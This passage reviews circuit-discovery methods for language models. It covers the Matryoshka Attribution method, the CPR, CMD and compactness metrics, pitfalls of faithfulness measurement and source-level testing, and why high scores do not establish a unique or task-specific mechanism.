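The method that led the benchmark in September 2026, from *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns one score per edge by training instead of combining other methods. At each step, the program draws a random circuit size k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring edges, and replaces what the others carry with values from the corrupted input. It then adjusts the scores to improve the circuit's answer. Training produces a single ranking of the edges, and a researcher can use it to cut a circuit of any size.

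Its average CPR on the official leaderboard was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every model-task pair, by 45.9% to 343%.

A perfect copy of the model would score about 1 on CPR, so a score of 5.6 means the circuits favored the right answer several times as strongly as the model did. The program trains its scores to increase how strongly the circuits favor the right answer, so the result shows that the method finds edges that promote that answer, but it doesn't show that the circuits behave like the model. If the circuits' faithfulness were 5.6 at every size, their CMD would be about 4.6.

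Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can hide low values at others. Large circuits also dominate the area CPR measures, and even a random ranking of edges scores about 0.25. They propose another measure, compactness, which is based on how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits. On compactness, their method either beat integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG, or came close behind it, depending on which parts of the model they scored.

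### Running the combined circuit

Running a combined circuit reveals when the average is incoherent, as simulating the neuron with average conductances did. In the worked example, one run shows that {s} fails. A researcher who knows the three original circuits can then add p, q or r and test again.

The result depends on which edges the test freezes. Many studies use source-level testing, which keeps every edge leaving a component if the circuit contains any of them. Makou and colleagues found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. If s, p, q and r all left the same component, source-level testing of {s} would also keep p, q and r, and {s} would pass.

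Faithfulness can also be misleading when measured on a single sentence. Wu and colleagues describe a sentence for which the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, while that of a larger circuit was off by about 80. They attribute such extreme values to sentences on which the full model's answer barely changes between the original and the corrupted input, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. For these sentences, the difference between the circuit's margin and the model's is more informative.

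A circuit that passes a strict test may not be the mechanism the network uses. Chen and colleagues found two circuits that both pass, but a high score for either one, or for a combination, cannot show which matters more in normal operation. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for a task are active in the model at once. Makou and colleagues found circuits that could replace one another, and describe them as different subsets of edges that carry out one computation. Task accuracy cannot be used to choose between these interpretations, because both predict that many circuits will work.

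A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. For EAP-IG circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues, who studied small networks, note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network's behaviour can accept any circuit that does so reliably. For those who want to know how the network computes its answer, they suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to justify each omission.
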